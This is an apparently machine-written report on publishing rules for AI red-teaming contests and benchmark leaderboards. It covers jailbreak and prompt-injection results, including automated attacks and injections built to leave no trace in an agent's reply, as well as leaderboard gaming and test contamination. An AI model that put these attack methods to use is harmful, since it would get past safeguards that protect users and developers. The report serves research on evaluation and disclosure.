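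Results from OpenAI suggest that both could be partly right. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a version of the fake-reasoning attack that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the rate was below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model. Training on such attacks greatly reduced the weakness but did not eliminate it, and OpenAI had to train new models to make that progress. Thirty days will often be too short if a repair has to wait for the next model, but may be plenty if the developer can update a separate filter.

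**Misuse** is the other main reason to wait. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models. One reply is that determined attackers can find what they need anyway. Research by one of the two combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of harmful requests in two of four leading models. GPT-Red also succeeded in 84% of the scenarios it faced in a replica of Gray Swan's contest.

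This reply only partly convinces me. The combined techniques were easy to use because somebody had published them, so each new publication could add another. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest training runs of this kind, which few criminals could match. A prompt that makes a chatbot swear is also less dangerous than one that helps someone build a chemical weapon, so it needs less protection, and a single waiting period for every attack makes little sense.

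Keeping prizes fair justifies a shorter delay in publishing attacks. If Gray Swan had published attacks during its 2025 challenge, testers could have copied them to climb a leaderboard that also led to fast-tracked job interviews. Publishing between waves would not have fully solved this problem, because an attack template from the first week might have worked on the second week's behaviours, and the largest prizes counted breaks from the whole event. Once the organiser has settled the prizes, this reason for delay no longer applies.

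The duplicates in the 2025 results support earlier release, but under the rules each tester could earn money for breaking the same targets, so a list of earlier attacks might mainly have increased copying. If the organiser paid only for new failures, a summary of which targets had been broken and which types of attack had worked might prevent much of the duplication without revealing any prompts.

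**Outside checking** needs more detail than a summary, because errors in an analysis are hard to find from a list of winners. After the Kaggle contest, ndurner discovered that the chart in his award-winning submission used the wrong baseline, which reversed the direction of one effect. He corrected it and set out to provide the exact prompts and code so that others could repeat the work. He had also found that results varied widely between runs and between the companies hosting the model.

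Organisers can arrange checks without involving the public. UK AISI experts handled appeals in the 2025 challenge, and government institutes can examine the full data from the later contest. However, outsiders then have to trust people the organiser chose. Gray Swan sells security services to several of the developers whose models it ranks, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as Forbes reports. Both facts are reasons to want independent reruns, though neither implies that the rankings are wrong. Gray Swan does offer to evaluate models on its full set of attacks on request.

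OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons, under agreements that forbid testers from discussing their findings without permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such agreements drive some capable testers away and lead others to post their attacks on social media immediately. Their evidence that testers stay away consists mainly of online comments, so it does not show how many do. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a tester may warn another developer whose model is vulnerable to the same attack.

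Their alternative follows the practice of CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. An independent body would receive each attack, tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and give developers limited time to fix the flaw. The tester could then publish the work and take credit, and the body would report how long each developer took. In some cases, full prompts would stay confidential and testers could describe the method only in general terms. Telling all developers at once seems the strongest part of this proposal, because so many attacks transfer between models. The proposal would not help testers in a live contest, though, because they could not see rivals' attacks until the embargo ended.

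### Why comparing contests cannot isolate disclosure

Testers succeeded in about 3.5% of attempts in the 2025 agent challenge, 3.2% in the prompt injection contest and 4.0% at SaTML. The contests differed in more than their release rules, so these similar rates don't justify concluding that the rules made no difference. SaTML entrants attacked older models to extract a six-character secret and could automate their attempts. Gray Swan's 2025 entrants had to write attacks by hand and competed for a much larger prize pool, and many of their targets were agents that could use tools. In the prompt injection contest, most attacks counted only if they also left no trace in the agent's reply to the user.

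All three contests kept attacks private during the competition, so their data can't show what testers would have done if they had seen a rival's prompt. Publication rules may also affect who enters. A contest that publishes entrants' work may attract people who want to build a reputation and deter those who earn money from secret techniques.

Statistical adjustment can remove some differences between testers. RedTeam Arena rates players, models and target words together, and estimates a player's chance of winning as

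eᵖ / (eᵖ + eᵐ⁺ᵗ)

where p is the player's strength, m is the model's resistance and t is the difficulty of the word. A model that happens to face strong players therefore does not lose rating unfairly. But if the organiser published an attack that helped every player equally, the formula could not tell whether the players had become stronger or the models weaker, because only the difference between p and m + t affects the result. The organiser would need something fixed for comparison, such as a group of testers who had not seen the attack.

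Gray Swan's regular rounds offer a chance to create such a group. The simplest design would publish the attacks on half of the tasks and hide the rest, but a tester who read a versatile template for one task could also use it on tasks whose attacks were hidden. Disclosure would then appear to have less effect than it really did. The organiser would have to divide the testers instead, and keep the groups from talking to each other.

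## Scoreboards and shared solutions in benchmark competitions

Unlike red-teaming organisers, benchmark organisers can usually check public scores against final scores on data that no team has seen. If a team's public score is well above its final score, the public score reflects something other than skill. This can happen even when entrants see only their own scores.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

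*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no skill. Suppose a contest has 12,000 yes-or-no questions. The organiser uses 4,000 for the public leaderboard and 8,000 for the final ranking, and doesn't tell entrants which are which. One entrant submits 500 sets of answers, all chosen by coin flips.

Each set gets about half of the 4,000 public questions right, though luck typically moves the number by about 32 in either direction. The entrant discards every set that scored below 50%, which leaves roughly 250 sets with an average score of 50.6%. For each question, the entrant then submits the answer that most of the remaining sets gave. This majority vote is right on about 58% of the public questions. It is right on only half of the other 8,000 questions, because none of the scores depended on them.

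| Random sets submitted | Public score with 4,000 public questions | Public score with 40,000 public questions | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.5% | 51.1% | 50% |
| 500 | 57.9% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 65.5% | 55.0% | 50% |

An entrant who reverses every answer in the below-average sets, instead of discarding those sets, can use all 500 and reach about 61% with 4,000 public questions.

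This is an extreme form of adaptive overfitting, and honest teams can do a milder version by accident. A team that tries fifty small changes and keeps those that raised its public score will keep some that were only lucky. Rounding scores more coarsely does not necessarily help. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places when Blum and Hardt wrote, but their proof also covers rounding to the nearest 1.6 percentage points in a contest with 4,000 public questions.

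Kaggle's main protection is to calculate the final ranking from separate data, as *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains. This protects the prizes but not the public leaderboard, which teams use during the contest to decide whether to continue.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, reveals a new score only when a team has clearly beaten its own record. The organiser first chooses a minimum improvement, such as one percentage point. Each time a team submits, the algorithm does the following:

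1. It calculates the submission's error rate on the public questions.
2. It compares this with the error rate currently on display for that team. A team's first submission always counts as an improvement.
3. If the new rate is lower by more than the minimum, it rounds the new rate to the nearest multiple of the minimum and displays it.
4. Otherwise, it displays the old rate again.

| Submission | Actual error on the public questions | Error needed for a new score | Error displayed |
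|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | Any | 30% |
| 2 | 29.4% | Below 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.7% | Below 29% | 29% |
| 4 | 35.0% | Below 28% | 29% |
| 5 | 28.1% | Below 28% | 29% |

The random-answer attack depends on knowing which answer sets scored slightly above 50%. Under the Ladder, entrants learn this only about answer sets that break their own previous record, and each record makes the next one less likely. In 500 random tries, an entrant would break or establish a record about seven times even with no minimum improvement, so the majority vote would have about seven useful answer sets instead of 250.

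The proof that this works against every strategy uses a counting argument. With a minimum improvement of one percentage point, a team's displayed error can change only about a hundred times. A list of the submissions that changed the display, with the new value each time, records everything the team learned from the scoreboard during the contest. There are relatively few such lists, so a given strategy can lead to relatively few different submissions. A standard statistical bound for submissions chosen in advance then covers all of them at once.

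With k submissions, n public questions and a suitable minimum improvement, the displayed error is very likely to stay within a constant multiple of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

of the true error of the team's best submission so far. The true error is the rate the submission would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the random-answer attack can produce a gap that grows in proportion to √(k/n). If a team makes 10,000 submissions instead of 100, that gap becomes ten times as large, while the Ladder's bound rises by only about 11% when there are 4,000 public questions.

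The guarantee is still loose for a contest of normal size. With 500 submissions and 4,000 questions, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees only that the displayed error is within about 22 percentage points of the true error, at 95% confidence. Even with a million questions, the margin would be about 3.5 points.

Their experiments are more encouraging. They tested a version of the Ladder that automatically sets the minimum improvement at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the team's best. It showed only a small bias under a random-answer attack adapted to exploit it. They also applied it to 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, and it produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's own leaderboard. There had been little overfitting in that contest, so this second test shows that the Ladder preserves a sound ranking, but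 not that it can correct one distorted by overfitting.

**Entrants lose information** whenever the Ladder withholds a score. In the example above, the team's fifth submission was its best and its fourth was much worse than any before it, but the team saw 29% after both. Small improvements eventually count, because the algorithm compares each submission with the displayed score, not with the last attempt. Until then, a team exploring unfamiliar methods cannot tell whether a submission fell just short of the required improvement or did far worse.

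Duplicate accounts also weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest that organisers who can't prevent duplicates run one Ladder for each position on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

### Submission limits and fresh tests

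Most organisers rely on simpler limits. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) gives the rules of a red-teaming contest with a $30,000 prize. Teams submitted prompts intended to make a language model misbehave, and software judged whether the prompts had worked. From late July to the start of November, teams could make five submissions a day and compare scores on a leaderboard. In the five-day test phase that followed, they faced a different model and could make only five submissions in total. People then evaluated the top ten teams' entries to decide the final ranking.

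The limit of five submissions a day was generous, allowing 490 over 98 days, almost as many as in the random-answer example. The other rules gave more protection, because a trick that worked only on the first model was useless in the test phase, and human judges could reject prompts that had merely fooled the software.

In a privacy exercise run by the US standards institute NIST, entrants tried to work out which records were in a model's training data. They received scores only at scheduled updates, with up to three attempts counted each time. Each answer was yes or no, so a random-answer attack could work in principle, but three attempts at a time would make it slow.

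Records from Kaggle suggest that adaptive overfitting is usually mild when the final ranking uses separate data. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, examined 57 contests with cash prizes and found a correlation of 0.99 between public and final scores. However, that correlation covers weak and strong submissions together, and the differences that decide prizes are tiny by comparison, so it can be high even when the order of the top submissions changes. The eventual winner was in the public top three in about 79% of the contests.

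Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is often mild because teams may voluntarily follow the Ladder's rule, using the public score only to check whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best and ignoring smaller changes.

### Do leaderboards keep teams working?

A somewhat inaccurate leaderboard may still be worth having if it gets entrants to do more work. Lemus and Marshall tried to measure this effect, but all 57 contests had a live leaderboard, so they had no real contests without one for comparison. They built a mathematical model of how a team decides whether to submit again or quit, and estimated teams' costs and abilities from their actual behavior. They then calculated what the same teams would have done without a leaderboard.

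In this comparison, the leaderboard increased the number of submissions by 21% on average and the highest score by 1.7%. Most of the extra submissions came from the stronger teams. The increase tended to be larger when a submission cost more relative to the prize, because teams without a leaderboard stopped too early for fear of wasting work. It was also larger when strong teams' scores varied widely, because the lead changed more often and trailing teams had more reason to continue.

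Their model isolates incentives by leaving out learning. Each team has a fixed distribution of possible scores, so seeing a rival's score does not improve its next submission. The 21% is therefore an estimate of the leaderboard's net effect on teams' willingness to work, including the teams it discourages. The top score is higher because good teams make more submissions.

To check the result without the model, Lemus and Marshall ran 44 contests for students at the University of Illinois and randomly chose half to have a leaderboard. The contests with a leaderboard received significantly more submissions and had higher top scores. This experiment measures the whole effect of a leaderboard, including anything students learned from it. It is good evidence that this effect can be positive, although students in small contests may respond differently from teams competing for $30,000, the average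 prize on Kaggle.

Lemus and Marshall found no sign that Kaggle teams timed their submissions strategically, although theory predicts that contestants who can see earlier results will wait until the end. About 20% of submissions arrived in the last tenth of a contest and only 6% in the first tenth. New teams joined at a steady rate throughout, so more teams were active later, which explains most of the rise. Kaggle teams can also try again after a rival passes them, which reduces the advantage of going last.

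A later paper, *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023), found that organisers can also improve results by making prizes depend on what happens during the contest, instead of only on the final ranking.

### Learning from ratings in design contests

Entrants can learn much more from scores when they don't know what the judge wants. *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development* (Gross, 2017) studied 4,294 online logo contests, in which a company paid a few hundred dollars for the best design. A typical contest drew 35 designers and 115 designs. The company could rate designs from one to five stars during the contest, and often rated only some of them.

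This let Gross compare designers who saw the rating of their first design before making a second with designers who received theirs too late to use it.

| Rating of first design | Chance of a better second design, rating not yet seen | Chance of a better second design, rating seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 26% | 51% |
| 2 stars | 27% | 41% |
| 3 stars | 17% | 26% |
| 4 stars | 6% | 11% |

A low rating is useful because it gives the designer a reason to abandon an idea. Designers with high ratings have less room to improve and less reason to change direction.

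Ratings also affected who stayed. After their first rating, highly rated designers were 50% more likely to continue than poorly rated ones. But even good designers tended to stop when the ratings showed they were almost certain to win or almost certain to lose.

Gross then estimated designers' costs and simulated the contests under different rules. Ratings reduced the total number of designs but increased the number of top-rated ones. The increase was 4.5-fold when the company rated as many designs as in the real contests and 5.5-fold when it rated every design. The number of top-rated designs rose almost ninefold when ratings could only help designers improve, but barely rose when ratings could only influence who continued. In these simulations, learning therefore produced nearly all of the benefit, and discouragement cancelled part of it.

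Designers in the simulations did better still when they saw only their own ratings, because they could learn from the feedback without finding out that a rival was far ahead. This supports the advice from the theory of contest feedback to tell people about their own successes but not about other people's. The exact multiples depend on Gross's model of why designers quit, but the figures on second designs come directly from the contests.

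Private feedback would not prevent adaptive overfitting, because the random-answer attack uses only the entrant's own scores. In a logo contest, the designer has to satisfy the company, so learning the company's opinion really does improve the work. A benchmark's public score only estimates ability, and teams can learn its accidental features as well as the task. A benchmark organiser therefore has to withhold some of the feedback that made Gross's designers better.

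Competition can also affect how varied the work is. *Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2020), a related study of logo contests, measured how much each design resembled earlier ones. More intense competition led designers to try original ideas instead of adjusting their old ones, but very heavy competition led them to quit. An organiser who wants coverage might accept losing some participants in exchange for originality, provided enough remain.

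### Publicly shared code

Kaggle entrants can publish their code during a contest, in notebooks that anyone can read and run. This discloses content on a large scale, but its effect is much harder to estimate than the effect of disclosing scores, because contests with more shared code may also have larger prizes, easier tasks or more experienced teams, any of which could raise the final scores.

Researchers have used the notebooks mainly for other purposes. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) collected about 1,500 shared scripts from 28 Kaggle contests to distinguish creative work from routine work. Creative work includes extracting titles such as "Doctor" from passengers' names to estimate their age and social status. The study uses the scripts to measure effort, so it does not show whether publishing them helped or discouraged anyone.

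A contest on controlling power grids gives some evidence about who shares. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that the organisers offered $200 and $400 prizes for public submissions, both to the earliest teams to pass a minimum score and to the highest scorers. Almost nobody shared anything in the first two weeks. Sharing increased sharply after the organisers published a stronger example program, and activity rose towards the end of the sharing period. But the leading teams did not want to reveal their best programs, so other teams won the sharing prizes.

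The theory of withholding predicts this when a head start is worth more than the prize for giving it up. A collection of public solutions may therefore leave out the best methods until the contest ends. The organisers offered the sharing prizes and released the stronger example program in the same contest, so we can't tell how much of the rise in activity came from reading other teams' work.

Automated entrants could provide a cleaner test. *CoMind* (2025) assembled 15,733 public notebooks and 12,951 discussions from Kaggle contests, all posted before the deadlines, with their dates. A researcher could replay each contest with two identical groups of AI agents, giving one group the notebooks in the order they appeared and the other group only the scores. The difference in final scores would measure what the agents learned from the code. It would not measure discouragement, because agents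 don't lose interest when a prize seems out of reach. More than half of the notebooks received fewer than ten votes, so the researcher would also have to decide whether to show agents all of them or only the popular ones, which human entrants were most likely to read.

### Choosing which results to publish

Chatbot Arena's users type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A formula similar to RedTeam Arena's converts the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that developers could test several private versions of a model on the site at once and publish only the version they preferred. It identified 10 private models from Google and 27 from Meta that were tested between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release Llama 4. Meta's total rises to 43 if a separate leaderboard for models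 that handle images is included.

Publishing only the best of several scores biases the result upward, even if every version of the model is equally good. Suppose a developer tests 27 identical copies of a model, and each score has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true one. No votes are falsified and each score is unbiased by itself, but the developer introduces a bias by choosing which score to publish after seeing them all.

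Singh and colleagues tested this with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them worked. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the study on the grounds that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can choose the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

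LMArena's criticism of the study's simulation is stronger. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena notes that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, and that the researchers chose this variation themselves. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive.

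New votes remove the luck from a score, as Kaggle's separate final data does, but not the advantage of adapting a model to the site's users. LMArena sees no harm in this, since testing helps developers identify models that people prefer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns, however, that models may overfit to the formats and topics popular on the site, which would raise their scores there more than their performance elsewhere.

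Private testing also gives developers material for such adaptation. When Singh and colleagues went from one version on the site to three, the share of the site's prompts that they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on data that was 70% from the site. It won 49.9% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, against 23.5% for a model trained without that data, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that such data can help a great deal on similar questions, but it does not measure how many points the data would add on the site itself.

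The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about private testing. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the system could handle, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models. Even if every developer had the same permission, a university that trains one model would benefit less because it has no other versions to choose from.

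LMArena had already promised to update its rules after a related dispute in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. By September 2025, LMArena's policy was to mark the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived after the model's release (*Leaderboard Policy*, 2025). In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena had proposed this mark only for developers who tested more than ten versions in parallel.

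The organisation now calls itself Arena. Its April 2026 rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, added a safeguard for models that appear on the site before their general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and must release it within two weeks of the score. The most recent version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these requirements and adopts some of Singh and colleagues' recommendations.

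| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private versions | Developers receive private scores and can withdraw an unreleased model during testing |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers can test several, within the system's capacity |
| Show users the models whose scores are least certain more often | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
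| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena decides which models to retire, with no quotas |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test or suppress the score. Selective reporting is still possible for unreleased models, and the preliminary mark addresses only the part of the advantage that comes from luck. Publishing the number of private versions behind each score would reveal less than Singh and colleagues asked for, but it would at least let readers judge how much choice the developer had.

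### Published solutions in training data

An AI model can also gain an unfair advantage if its training data contains the test answers. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include old contests and their winning solutions. Publishing solutions after the deadline cannot affect the result for human entrants, but it may amount to full content disclosure for a model that takes the same test two years later.

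*AgentGA* (2026) faces this problem because its benchmark is built from past Kaggle contests, and the models it tests may have seen task descriptions, discussions of leaked data or complete solutions during training. The paper therefore warns against treating its comparisons with human contestants as a measure of solving each task from scratch. Comparing two systems built on the same model is safer because any knowledge of the tasks from training is available to both. But one system may be better at getting the model to recall that knowledge, and the paper does not measure how much this affects the results.

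SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, had the same weakness. Its tasks come from problems that programmers had already fixed in open-source software, so the answers were public before the benchmark existed. The Decoder and Epoch AI reported that OpenAI released an audit in February 2026 and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined the 138 problems, just over a quarter of the benchmark, that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions.

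Memorised answers raise scores, while faulty tests lower them. The two faults can also interact, since a model that remembers the published fix may pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that models tended to fail, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. The problems with faulty tests still make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, which is far more than the difference in scores between closely ranked models.

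One remedy is to keep replacing the questions. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* presents its constant supply of new prompts as a way to reduce contamination. A benchmark organiser could similarly write new questions each year and publish the old ones once they are retired. This form of delayed disclosure lets outsiders check past results.

Scores from different years are hard to compare. Suppose a new model gets 70% on last year's published questions and 60% on this year's. It may have memorised some of the old answers, or the new questions may be harder. The organiser can check by giving both sets to an older model whose training ended before either existed. If the older model also scores ten points lower on the new set, the new questions are probably harder. If it scores the same on both, memorisation is the more likely explanation.

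Organisers can also seal the test so that developers never see the questions or answers. This keeps solutions out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for faulty tests like those OpenAI found. They have to trust the organiser to check for errors or give independent auditors access. If the organiser sends the questions to a model over its developer's network, the developer may be able to record them, so Sculley and colleagues would count such a test as leaked.

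Entrants can also exploit repeated scoring on a sealed test. The entrant who submitted 500 sets of coin flips never saw a correct answer and would have reached the same 58% on a sealed test that returned a score each time. An organiser who seals the questions therefore still has to limit the number of scores or use something like the Ladder to decide which ones to reveal.
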